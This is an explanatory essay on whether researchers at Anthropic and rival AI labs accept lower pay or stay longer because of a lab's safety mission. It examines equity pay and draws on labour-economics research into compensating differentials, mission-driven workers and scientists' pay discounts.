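# Mission, Pay and Retention at Anthropic and Rival AI Labs

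## The labs, their missions and the three questions

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they hire from the same small pool of researchers. Since 2025 they have competed for these people with pay that is commonly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and, in a few reported cases, with signing bonuses of $100 million. Anthropic's leaders say their employees are harder to lure away than other labs' because these employees joined to help make advanced AI safe. Investors and journalists have repeated this explanation, usually alongside figures in which Anthropic keeps more of its staff than its rivals do.

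### What each lab says it is for

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company is best known for its Claude models, and its stated purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Willison (2026) reviewed its corporate documents up to 2024 and found one change of wording. The 2021 version aimed at humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

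Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed that October before selling shares to the public. Its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The board decides how much weight safety gets in any one decision, and Anthropic says the arrangement gives directors latitude.

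OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, according to *Our structure*, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation with the same mission.

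The wording of that mission has changed much more than Anthropic's. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares OpenAI's tax filings. The early versions described a goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and every version before the latest mentioned either safe AI or AI that "safely" benefits humanity. The filing for 2024 has neither phrase. OpenAI says its goal has not changed, and its *About* page still describes the company as building "safe and beneficial AGI". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the omission, takes it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety.

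The legal position is less one-sided than that suggests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a condition requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. On paper, that duty is stricter than the one Anthropic's directors owe, which is to balance three sets of interests. It would be hard to tell from the two companies' legal documents alone which is more committed to safety.

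Google DeepMind is Google's AI research arm, formed by merging DeepMind, which started in 2010, with the in-house Google Brain team. Its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to the careers material in the lab's *Finding humour in AI*.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang and a rather different purpose. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone", meaning AI beyond human ability that each person directs towards their own goals. The letter has only a short passage on safety risks, but *The Future is for Everyone*, a longer statement of August 2026, sets out a theory of safety, which is to spread the technology widely so that no person, company, government or AI holds too much power. Zuckerberg also says he does not understand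 why people who expect AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it, which is roughly how critics see Anthropic.

All four companies claim to be doing good, and at least three have a stated safety mission, meaning a public claim that the lab exists to make advanced AI safe or beneficial. Their missions differ in degree and kind. Anthropic gives the danger of AI a more central place in how it describes itself, and it tests whether job candidates agree. But a researcher could also choose Meta out of conviction, if they think concentrated power is the real threat, or Google DeepMind, if they want AI to cure diseases. When people discuss the mission of Anthropic's staff, they nearly always mean one particular mission, and employees of the other labs are not a control group of people without a mission.

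### How a lab pays a researcher

Researchers are paid in cash, as salary and sometimes a bonus, and in shares. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, found that Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade.

The share part of pay is an equity grant, an award of shares or share options that becomes the employee's property over time. This process is called vesting, and an employee who leaves loses whatever has not yet vested. Anthropic grants both options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares when the employee has met the conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Total compensation is the sum of salary, bonus and the value of share awards.

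Shares make pay hard to compare because their value can change. In a hypothetical case, a researcher joins a private lab on a salary of $350,000, with a grant of 40,000 shares that vest in equal parts over four years. The shares are worth $20 each when she signs and $80 two years later, after the lab has done well.

| | First year, at the price on joining | Third year, at the new price |
|---|---|---|
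| Salary | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| 10,000 shares vesting | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Total compensation | $550,000 | $1,150,000 |

Now a rival offers her $900,000 a year, all in cash. That is $250,000 less than she will actually receive by staying, but $350,000 more than the package she signed, so if she refuses, a newspaper could report that she turned down a fortune. She may well believe in her employer's mission, but refusing a pay cut is not evidence that she does.

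Suppose instead that the rival offers $1.5 million. If she still says no, and the two jobs are otherwise alike, she is giving up $350,000 a year. If her reason is the lab's purpose, that sum is a mission discount, meaning the pay a worker gives up, relative to the best comparable offer, to work for an employer whose mission they value. Both conditions are hard to check from outside. Whether the offers are comparable depends on her colleagues, her computing resources and what she expects the shares to be worth next year, and a cautious person would value shares at less than their current price because they could still fall.

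Shares in a private company are also difficult to sell. Our researcher has 20,000 vested shares, worth $1.6 million on paper, but she may not be able to use them to buy a house. Private labs deal with this through tender offers, organised sales in which staff may sell some of their shares. If her lab let her sell 5,000, she would collect $400,000 before tax and keep her job. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described such a plan in February 2026, nine months before Anthropic's stock market listing gave its staff a public market for their shares. Employees of Google and Meta already had one because both companies' shares trade publicly.

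### One claim, three questions

The popular account of Anthropic took its current form in the summer of 2025, when Meta was making very large offers to researchers at other labs. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports Amodei's remarks on a podcast that many of his employees had turned these offers down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Amodei added that Anthropic had not raised anyone's pay in response. The company assigns each recruit a level, does not negotiate it, and would not abandon that system for individual offers. He said he was confident that people were at Anthropic because they truly believed in the mission.

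A few days earlier, the venture capital firm SignalFire had made much the same case to start-up founders. Its *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) credits the company's retention chiefly to its mission and concludes that mission, among other things, is stronger than compensation alone. SignalFire wrote the piece with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting, who is not a neutral source, and the piece does not test its explanation against any other.

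The claim is that people take less money to work at Anthropic, and stay there, because of the mission. This raises three separate questions, and their answers can differ.

**Do researchers accept lower pay?** The answer depends on which offers people had and which they took. Amodei's account of the refusals is the closest the popular story comes to direct evidence, but it has the same weakness as the invented case above, because he did not say what the people who refused stood to receive by staying. Burleigh put Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion at the time. Six months later, Bloomberg reported that the company was planning its tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion. New shares issued in between would make the gain on each existing share smaller than those two numbers imply, but it was still very large. Nobody could have counted on that gain in advance, but an economist who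 had talked with people caught up in the bidding told Fortune (2025) that many of those who stayed were gambling on a later payoff.

**Does the mission cause the retention gap?** A two-year retention rate of 80 per cent means that 80 of every 100 people a lab hired are still there two years later. It doesn't measure why they stayed. Besides the mission, people stay because they have unvested shares or good colleagues, or because the company is winning. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue one's own technical approach among the things top researchers care about. A safety mission could still be what separates Anthropic from its rivals, even if nobody accepts lower pay to work there. SignalFire assumes that every leading employer offers great pay, in which case the mission works as a tie-breaker between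 well-paid jobs.

**Does mission language change whom the lab hires?** Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, and its recruiter told SignalFire that the company is comfortable rejecting excellent people who do not share its values. By August 2026, according to Fore, interviewers were reportedly asking candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Mission language might attract people who believe in the mission and put off everyone else, which economists call sorting, or it might teach ambitious applicants what to say. If sorting does work, it makes retention harder to explain, because unusually committed people may stay mostly for reasons they had before they joined, rather than because of anything the lab does after hiring them.

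The answer to one of these questions need not predict the answers to the others. Believers might take a pay cut to join a lab and then leave within a year because it disappointed them, so the lab would have a real mission discount but poor retention. Another lab might pay at the top of the market, keep nearly everyone, and use its interviews mainly to choose among a surplus of qualified applicants. Amodei seems less sure of the simple story than he was in 2025. In the summer of 2026, an unnamed source told Axios that Amodei had grown concerned about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. Many people mocked the remark online. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*, the engineer Gergely Orosz found it a strange complaint from a company that reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, including OpenAI.

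Anthropic's accounts suggest that its employees are well paid, whatever their commitment to its mission. The company's staff costs were $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that this was about $107,000 per worker per month. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the same filing, gives a headcount of 5,300 and puts share awards at $1.1 billion of the total. Excluding those awards, roughly $38,000 per worker per month remains for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

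These figures are accounting costs averaged over all staff, from salespeople to executives, so they are not what a typical researcher takes home. They also date from a year after the 80 per cent retention figure that established Anthropic's reputation as an employer. Even so, a company known for keeping its staff is paying them extremely well, so its high retention is not by itself evidence that they accept lower pay.

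The average does not rule out a mission discount among a smaller group. Anthropic pays by level and refuses to match individual offers, so the employees most likely to be giving up money are the few whom a rival would pay many times more than their colleagues. Amodei was talking about these people in 2025. Little is public about what they turned down or what they expected to gain by staying.

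## How a valued mission affects pay and loyalty

A lab can pay as much as any rival and still keep people because of its mission. Labour economists explain this through compensating differentials, which are pay differences that offset pleasant or unpleasant features of a job. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025) traces the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that wages vary with the ease, cleanliness and honour of the work. Employers have to pay extra to fill disagreeable jobs and can pay less for attractive ones.

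### What a worker will give up

The standard modern version of the theory comes from *The theory of equalizing differences* (Rosen, 1986). *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015), written for economics students at MIT, explains that Rosen treated a job as a tied sale, in which the worker sells labour and at the same time buys the job's other features. Features that workers value are called amenities. Examples include a short commute, the freedom to publish, and a purpose the worker believes in.

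Rosen's own example has clean workplaces and dirty ones. Each worker has a personal price for putting up with dirt, and takes the dirty job if it pays more than the clean one by at least that amount. For a mission the same rule runs the other way. A researcher takes the mission job if

pay at the mission lab + *v* > pay at the rival,

where *v* is the most money she would give up for the mission. If she values it at $300,000 a year and can earn $1m elsewhere, she will accept anything above $700,000.

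She could think AI safety is the most important problem in the world and still have a low *v*, because she could take the higher salary and donate the difference. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* gives two reasons why people might not see donating as equal to working at the lab. Donors cannot fully control what an organisation does with their money, and many people want to take part in the work themselves. *v* can also be negative, since a researcher who thinks a lab's warnings about AI are overblown, or bad for the field, might want extra pay to work there.

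Employers cannot directly observe these values, and they usually have more than one post to fill. Suppose a lab offers everyone the same salary. It can lower that salary only as long as enough people still want to come, so the limit depends on the marginal hire, the last person it needs to fill its posts. Everyone keener than the marginal hire would have come for less. The difference between their salary and the least they would have accepted is their surplus, which economists also call a rent.

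Pay therefore shows very little about how the typical employee feels. Williams points out that in Rosen's example of dirty jobs, the pay gap between dirty and clean work reflects only the marginal worker's preferences. The average person in a dirty job is far from indifferent and would stay even if the gap changed substantially. Surplus also depends on how much tastes differ. If tastes follow a bell curve, the average surplus grows as the curve widens, and it falls to zero if everyone feels the same.

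### Matching people to missions

Everyone in Rosen's example would prefer clean air, other things being equal, but people disagree more about missions. A researcher who wants to slow down dangerous AI and one who wants to make powerful AI available to everyone may both be idealists, but neither would take a pay cut to work at the lab the other prefers. Besley and Ghatak built their 2005 model around this kind of disagreement.

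In the model, one employer and one worker undertake a project that succeeds or fails. The more effort the worker makes, the likelier success becomes, but the employer can't observe effort and so pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for success. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets a personal benefit from success, written θ. She gets a smaller benefit at an employer with a different mission, and none at an ordinary profit-seeking firm. Her effort equals the bonus plus θ, so an employer can replace part of the bonus with motivation. When workers have good outside offers, the employer's best choice is

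bonus = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − θ,

where *u* is the value of the outside offer and *w* is the fixed wage. If *w* is zero and *u* is 0.32 (the units are arbitrary), a worker with no interest in the mission needs a bonus of 0.8, and a worker whose θ is 0.3 needs only 0.5. If rivals become more productive and push *u* up to 0.405, the two bonuses rise to 0.9 and 0.6. The motivated worker still costs 0.3 less, but a mission employer can't stand aside while the rest of the market gets richer.

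Besley and Ghatak also show that workers end up at employers who share their mission. Any other arrangement is unstable, because a worker and an employer who share a mission create more value together than a mismatched pair and can always agree on terms that leave both better off.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that workers are equally able and that employers can see what each one cares about. It also assumes that each mission has exactly as many devoted workers as there are posts at employers pursuing it, so no mission employer has to hire somebody who doesn't care. A small research group might come close to hiring only people who care about its mission, but a company with thousands of employees probably can't.

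### A hundred researchers

To see what growth does, imagine 100 equally able researchers who can each earn $1m a year on the open market. Twenty value one lab's mission at $300,000 a year, and the other 80 value it at nothing.

If the lab needs 15 people, it can fill every post from the committed 20 by paying them just over $700,000 each, since they are indifferent at exactly $700,000. If it needs 40, it must also recruit 20 people who do not care about the mission and will not come for less than $1m. If it pays everyone the same, it must pay $1m to all 40, including the 20 who would have accepted little more than $700,000.

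| | Lab with 15 posts | Lab with 40 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per person | $700,000 | $1m |
| Committed staff | 15 | 20 |
| Other staff | 0 | 20 |
| Value of the job to a committed employee | $1m | $1.3m |
| Committed employee's surplus over the market | none | $300,000 |
| Offer a rival needs to take a committed employee | just over $1m | just over $1.3m |
| Offer a rival needs to take anyone else | no such staff | just over $1m |

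Committed researchers value the mission at $300,000 in both columns. The small lab captures that value by paying them less, so any rival that offers slightly more than the market rate can hire them away. Employees of the larger lab keep that value, so the mission improves retention instead of lowering pay, and a rival has to offer more than $1.3m to hire one of them.

A mission discount and a retention advantage are to some extent alternatives. If a lab pays its believers as little as they will accept, their loyalty won't keep them when a rival offers more. An economist would find no discount in the larger lab's payroll, because everyone there earns the market rate. The discount would appear only if a committed employee turned down a rival's offer of, for example, $1.2m, giving up $200,000 a year. So the refusals that Amodei described in 2025 could be sincere even at a company that pays extremely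 well.

Growth is expensive for a lab like this. Employing 20 people costs it $14m a year, but employing 21 costs $21m, because it has to raise everyone else's pay to hire one more. Going from 20 people to 40 adds $26m to the annual wage bill. That is $1.3m per new hire, although each is paid only $1m. The lab will expand only if it thinks the extra work is worth that much.

In *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials and Rent Sharing in the U.S. Labor Market*, Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2019) applied the same reasoning to the whole US economy. In their model, employers cannot see an individual's tastes, so a firm that wants to grow has to raise pay for all its workers of a given skill, and those who would have stayed for less gain a surplus. Using US business and worker tax records from 2001 to 2015, they estimate that workers would on average give up 13 per cent of their wages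 to stay in their current jobs. The average surplus in the invented lab with 40 posts is similar, at $150,000, or 15 per cent of pay. But the US estimate covers everything people like about their jobs, including the commute and the hours, so a mission could account for only part of it.

Real preferences vary more gradually than the two blocks in this example. Suppose instead that the keenest researcher values the mission at $295,000, the next at $290,000, and so on down to nothing for the sixtieth. The lab would have to pay each researcher $775,000 to fill 15 posts, $900,000 to fill 40 and the full $1m to fill 60. Average surplus would rise from $35,000 to $97,500 and then to $147,500. As the lab hires more people, the mission's main effect still shifts from lowering pay to strengthening retention, but the shift is gradual.

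How far this applies to actual workplaces depends on how much people disagree about which employers are attractive. If they all wanted the same things, nobody would have a special reason to stay anywhere. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree about which firms pay the most but disagree about which ones they would like to work for. In the Becker Friedman Institute's *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities*, Humlum, Rasmussen and Rose (2025) asked more than 20,000 people in Denmark who had recently changed jobs for the lowest pay at which they would return to their old one. People who moved to a job with 10 per cent higher pay lost amenities worth about 5 per cent on average. Differences between firms that applied to everyone explained only 0.7 percentage points of that loss. The rest came from how well each person and job matched, in pay and in preferences.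 Danish job changers differ greatly from AI researchers, but the result suggests that average opinions of an employer are a poor guide to what keeps any one person there.

### What should happen as a lab grows

If the number of committed researchers stays the same, the discount shrinks as the lab grows. Mas describes such employers as "moving through" the distribution of preferences, first hiring the people who like them most and then having to appeal to people who like them less. The largest discounts should therefore be at small labs and in the early years of big ones. But the discount depends on the lab's size relative to the number of committed researchers, which can also grow. If 50 of the 100 researchers came to value the mission at $300,000, the lab could fill its 40 posts at $700,000 again.

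Newer hires are also likely to care less about the mission. In the example, the first 15 people are all committed, but if the lab then grows to 40, at most five of the next 25 can be committed. Amodei's reported worry that new people were coming for the money is therefore to be expected at a fast-growing company, even if its recruiters are as careful as ever. If a rival offered $1.1m to all 40, only the 20 who don't care about the mission would leave, and the lab's retention rate would drop to 50 per cent.

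A lab loses most of this advantage against a rival with a similar mission. If the committed researchers value the rival's mission just as highly, the rival can hire them from the larger lab for slightly more than $1m, because they give up nothing by leaving. If they value its mission at $200,000, it must pay slightly more than $1.1m. A safety-focused lab might therefore lose few people to Meta but many to a start-up founded by its own former staff with the same aims. Figures on where leavers went would show this difference, which an overall retention rate would hide.

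A lab competing with another that has the same mission can lose its staff's loyalty before it has to raise their pay. If the two labs had eight posts each, both could still pay $700,000, because together they would need only 16 of the 20 committed people. With 15 posts each, they would need 30 people, and both would have to pay $1m.

A mission can be hard for rivals to copy. Mas notes that easily replicated amenities, such as health insurance and retirement plans, are now available in most American jobs for college graduates. A company's culture is harder to copy, in part because it can go back to its founders' principles. Acting on a mission also costs money. *Workers’ Motivation and Quality of Services in Mission-Driven Sectors* (Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer, 2025) presents a model in which organisations choose whether to be mission-oriented before they compete for staff and customers. Mission-oriented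 organisations in the model have higher unit costs but attract better-motivated workers. Any lab can write "safe" and "beneficial" on its website, and most have. A mission that requires a lab to delay products for testing should be harder to imitate, because delays are much more expensive.

### Uniform pay, known offers and belief

The example assumes that the lab pays everyone alike. If it could identify the believers and pay them $700,000 while paying the others $1m, its wage bill would fall from $40m to $34m. The believers would lose their surplus, and with it their reason to refuse a modest raise elsewhere. Employers in Besley and Ghatak's model can do this because they can see each worker's type. At a real employer, workers would stop admitting their commitment to the mission if doing so cut their pay by $300,000 a year.

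Resentment also limits how much less an employer can pay workers who value its mission. Barigozzi and Manna (2017), in *Envy in Mission-Oriented Organizations*, studied workers who would donate some of their labour to a cause but also care about fairness. When the mission is important, the ablest employees see their pay as less fair than their colleagues do, and the employer has to pay them extra to compensate. Anthropic pays by level, which is close to uniform pay, at least in the packages it offers. Actual earnings vary more, because two engineers at the same level may hold shares granted at very different prices.

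Rivals are under no such constraint and can offer one person $3m without raising anyone else's salary. Valuing the mission at $300,000 would not be enough to make that person refuse. This makes it hard to explain the 2025 refusals by the mission alone. If researchers turned down packages worth many times their pay, either they valued the mission at an enormous sum or something else kept them, such as the shares they already held.

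Staff could put an enormous price on the mission. Mas points out that workers who can command better jobs generally take some of the improvement as amenities and some as pay. Someone who already has $20m may care little about another million and a great deal about what she works on. If so, *v* rises with wealth, and a lab that makes its staff rich could also be making them value the mission more. That would make the two explanations, money and mission, very hard to separate.

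Rosen's theory also assumes that workers and employers have perfect information. In practice, a researcher may stay for years at a job she would leave for a 10 per cent raise, because nobody has offered her one. Mas reviews models in which workers have to search for jobs and receive offers only occasionally. In these models, some jobs have both higher pay and better amenities than others, so people may stay in them without having unusual tastes. The most famous AI researchers probably know what rivals would pay them, but the thousands of less famous employees who make up most of a retention figure may not.

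Finally, people have to believe in the mission and expect the lab to keep to it. Suppose the committed researchers begin to doubt the lab, and the mission's value to them falls by half, to $150,000. At the larger lab, which pays $1m, the offer needed to poach one of them drops from just over $1.3m to just over $1.15m, and nobody has a reason to leave for an ordinary job. At the small lab, which pays $700,000, the job is worth only $850,000 to them, and all 15 would be better off taking $1m elsewhere. Market pay helps a lab keep its staff when they have doubts, so the lab with the largest mission discount has the most to lose.

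Besley and Ghatak call this danger mission drift. An employer that can change its mission after hiring people will struggle to recruit motivated workers, and an unexpected change will discourage those it already has. They suggest that a board of trustees could protect the mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is such an arrangement, and it may help persuade job candidates that the mission will last, even if its trustees never overrule anyone.

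### Why average pay misleads

Comparing average pay at two labs is a fair test for a mission discount only if the labs employ equally able people, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Even if Anthropic paid more than Google DeepMind, for example, its staff could still be accepting less than they could earn elsewhere.

Suppose a mission lab pays researchers $1.2m a year when they could earn $1.5m elsewhere, while its rival pays researchers their market value of $1m. Each of the mission lab's researchers gives up $300,000 a year, but comparing the labs' average pay would make this discount look like a $200,000 premium.

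Rosen's 1986 chapter, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012), argues that in ordinary labour markets, people who can earn more will give up some of that pay for better working conditions, just as they spend more on other things. Able people therefore end up with both higher pay and nicer jobs, and low-paid jobs tend to be the worst ones. A statistician who can't measure ability will see good conditions and good pay together and may conclude that nobody gives up pay for good conditions.

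In the usual statistical model, the problem looks like this:

log pay = *a* + *bX* + *cM* + *dA* + error.

*X* stands for things a researcher can measure, such as education and experience, *M* for the employer's mission, and *A* for ability that the data don't capture. If people accept lower pay to work for the mission, *c*, the coefficient on *M*, should be negative. But abler people earn more, so *d*, the coefficient on *A*, is positive. If they also tend to choose mission employers, leaving out *A* raises the estimate of *c*, perhaps above zero.

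Hwang, Reed and Hubbard (1992), in *Compensating Wage Differentials and Unobserved Productivity*, found that this bias can be "surprisingly large". They modelled workers who differ in tastes and productivity, with part of their productivity hidden from the statistician, and then applied the standard estimation method.

Research on working from home shows how hard such results are to interpret. In studies that offer people a choice between jobs, people on average accept lower pay to work from home. Yet Mas reports that jobs which allow it pay more than other jobs, even after economists control for education, occupation and industry, as if workers had to be compensated for being at home. These two findings alone suggest that the jobs go to people with skills that the data do not capture. But Mas also cites evidence that less productive workers are more likely to choose working from home, which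 should lower pay in those jobs. Mas concludes that the evidence is hard to reconcile without both hidden differences between workers and departures from perfect competition, such as firms sharing profits with staff.

Ability bias can also work in the other direction if a mission employer attracts devoted people who would earn less elsewhere. Barigozzi and Burani (2019), in *Competition for Talent when Firms' Mission Matters*, model a non-profit and a for-profit firm that compete for workers without knowing how able or motivated each one is. The pay gap reflects both the labour that motivated workers donate and the difference in ability between the two workforces. Either firm can pay more, depending on which has the competitive advantage.

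Successful companies tend to share their gains with their staff, and even perfect data on ability would not account for this. Mas finds that firms with higher pay also have better amenities, a consistent result across studies. A lab whose revenue is multiplying can offer high salaries, more computing power and time for safety research at once, whether or not its staff would accept less.

Following the same people from job to job is an obvious improvement because it removes the effect of personal traits that stay constant. Brown tried this in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market* (1980), using a survey of young American men, and still found many results with the wrong sign. Williams lists several possible reasons, including poor measurement of job characteristics and the fact that people do not change jobs at random. Lavetti reviews the decades of work that followed in *Compensating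 Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (2023) and similarly concludes that tracking individuals reduced the bias from unmeasured skill but exposed other biases that economists had paid less attention to.

A better method is to compare all the job offers one person receives at the same time. The candidate's ability is the same across the offers, so a lower offer from one employer can't be explained by that employer attracting weaker people. The economist Scott Stern used this method with young scientists in 2004. Applying it to an AI lab would mean collecting rejected offers as well as accepted ones, and valuing the shares in each as the candidate did at the time.

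## Pay discounts measured in science, charities and responsible firms

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) estimates how much pay young biologists give up for open science, meaning a job in which they may publish their discoveries and continue their own lines of research. Open science differs from a safety mission, but people value both for reasons beyond money, and employers give something up to provide them. Other economists have since looked for similar discounts in online job markets and across the Swedish private sector.

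### Several offers to the same biologist

A company might allow open science because scientists like it, or because it makes their research more productive. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, explains that these two reasons push pay in opposite directions. Scientists who like publishing will accept less money for the chance to do it. But if publishing makes a firm more productive, there is more money to divide, and scientists with other offers can bargain for some of it. Stern's model puts both effects into one formula, which in simplified notation is

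pay = γ × [*b* + (φ*e* − α)*S*].

Here γ is the scientist's ability and *b* is what each unit of ability is worth to any firm. *S* is 1 at firms with open science and 0 at the rest. Open science adds *e* to the value of each unit of ability, and the scientist receives a fraction φ of that gain. α is what open science is worth to her per unit of ability, because Stern assumes that abler scientists value it more.

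Suppose a scientist with an ability of 1 would earn $100,000 (*b*) at a firm that forbids publishing. Letting her publish creates $30,000 of extra value (*e*), of which she receives half (φ), and she values the freedom to publish at $25,000 (α). A firm that allows publishing pays her $90,000, which is $100,000 minus the $25,000 she gives up for the freedom, plus her $15,000 share of the extra value. The measured discount is only $10,000, even though publishing is worth $25,000 to her. A small discount, or none, can therefore hide a strong preference if the employers people like are also more productive and share the gains with them.

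Pay in this formula also rises with ability, so a comparison of different people could hide the discount entirely. Stern avoided this bias by comparing offers to the same person. He surveyed biology PhDs finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship, a temporary research post, at leading universities and medical centres. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer of a long-term job, which gave him 164 offers to compare. The offers were firm commitments because they placed legal obligations on the employer. For each offer, he recorded the starting salary, whether the scientist could publish, how strongly the employer encouraged publishing, and whether she could continue her existing projects.

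When Stern ignored who had received each offer, jobs that let biologists publish their research (open science) paid slightly more, although the difference could have been chance. He then added a fixed effect for each biologist, which compared each offer only with the same person's other offers, and found that these jobs paid less. With further controls, the estimated difference in log salary was −0.19, or 17 per cent lower pay (Williams rounds it to 20 per cent).

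The result held when Stern left out university jobs, which differ from company jobs in many other ways. He also checked whether some employers had made low offers because they weren't serious about hiring. Accepted offers looked much like rejected ones, which is some evidence against this. In a separate analysis, he ranked each person's offers by pay, and jobs with better colleagues and more freedom to choose projects tended to rank lower.

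The sample is small, and the method can't rule out other differences between the jobs. Firms that allow publishing might also have shorter hours or better job security. Stern's survey asked detailed questions to deal with this, but Williams questions how good the controls are. The salary measure also covers only base pay. If companies that let scientists publish also tended to grant them more shares, part of the discount would be salary replaced by shares.

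Publications also help scientists get their next job. A biologist who accepts $17,000 less to publish may be investing in her career or may care about open science for its own sake, and the data don't show which. The same doubt applies to a researcher who takes a lower offer from a prestigious AI lab, if a few years there would raise her pay elsewhere.

### How much the price varies

Stern estimated an average discount, while Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied how the amount of pay scientists would give up to publish varies among them. They surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing at almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to seek industry research jobs would give it up without extra pay.

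*The Price of Silence*, an earlier summary by Sauermann and Roach, describes a survey that asked 1,400 junior life scientists for their reservation wages, the lowest pay at which they would take a job. The survey described research jobs at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. The difference between a scientist's answers is the extra pay she would need to give up publishing. Some of the scientists regarded publishing as a burden.

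Pay depends on the marginal hire, so a secretive company with few jobs could fill them with people who don't care about publishing and pay no premium, even if the average scientist would want one.

In a working-paper version of the study, Sauermann and Roach (2011) report that scientists who wanted industry careers cared particularly little about publishing. Many would not accept lower pay for the chance to publish, and a company that wanted its scientists to publish might even have to reward them for it. Similarly, a lab's stated mission might not lower the pay its employees will accept if most of them applied for other reasons.

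In the 2014 study, the price of publishing was higher among candidates who valued recognition from their peers or contributing to society, and lower among those who cared more about money. Some wanted publications because they lead to better-paid jobs. Sauermann and Roach point out that scientists who accept lower pay in exchange for publishing, as an investment, may later demand higher pay or leave. A company could therefore find a real discount among its recruits and still lose them a few years later.

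Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. Stern's 17 per cent comes from biologists at leading institutions, so it could be too high for scientists in general. Sauermann and Roach found that the most able scientists expected higher pay than their colleagues even in jobs that let them publish, and that a publishing ban made the difference larger.

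The survey's main weakness is that nobody had to give up any money. Telling a researcher that you would sacrifice $20,000 for the freedom to publish is easier than turning down an actual offer. The answers from the third of industry-minded candidates who wanted nothing are more convincing, since these candidates had no obvious reason to understate how much they cared about science.

### What charities pay

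Studies comparing wages at charities and for-profit firms have produced mixed results, according to Burbano (2016), who cites Frank (1996) and Leete (2001) in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*. She thinks this is probably because it is hard to separate an employer's effect on pay from the kind of people who work there. If less productive workers tend to choose charities, as Preston (1989) suggested, wages will be lower there even if nobody is giving up pay to work at one. This would make the mission discount look larger than it is, whereas hidden differences between workers concealed the discount in Stern's data.

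The example of the hundred researchers gives another reason to expect mixed results. A small charity sector can pay less, but if non-profits run most of the hospitals or nurseries in a region, many of their staff won't care whether their employer is a non-profit and will want the market wage. A national average combines both situations, so it could show no gap even in a country where thousands of people had taken pay cuts to work for causes they believed in.

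A closer comparison for AI labs is between profit-seeking companies with different social aims. Comparing charities with companies is a poor test, because the labs are businesses whose staff can become rich.

### Lower bids for a responsible employer

Burbano made this comparison in two experiments with real, short-term jobs, and none of the workers knew they were in a study. She chose at random who would read about the employer's good works, so the two groups should have been equally able on average.

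In the first experiment, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents. She recruited 500 Americans and kept 434 after removing repeat participants and people who had clicked through without reading. Of these, 342 saw one of four versions of a message about the company's donations to charity, and 92 saw no such message. Everyone then said which payments, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task interpreting an image.

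The experiment gave people a reason to answer honestly. After they answered, the company picked a payment at random, and only workers who had said they would accept that amount could do the task and collect the money. Someone willing to work for 10 cents gained nothing by claiming to need 20. If the payment was 15 cents, she lost a job she wanted, and if it was 25, she would have received 25 anyway.

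Workers who saw a charity message asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents in the other group. In Burbano's regression, the reduction is about 12 per cent and only marginally significant, so it could fairly easily be due to chance.

The message's effect differed greatly between workers. Just over a quarter had perfect approval ratings from previous employers. Without the message, these workers wanted about 7 cents more than everyone else, and with it they wanted about 1 cent more. The message had no detectable effect on the rest. If this carried over to other jobs, a responsible employer would save money mainly on its best people, but the finding is based on small groups, since only 92 people in total didn't see the message.

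Burbano also asked workers how they interpreted the charity programme. Those who took it as a sign that the company treated its workers well had asked for about 3 cents less than those who didn't, even after she accounted for their other impressions. Whether workers said the programme made them feel good had no clear connection with the pay they had asked for. These are only correlations, but they complicate attempts to measure the value of a mission, because a purely selfish worker might accept less from a company with a good cause if she expects it to keep its promises to her.

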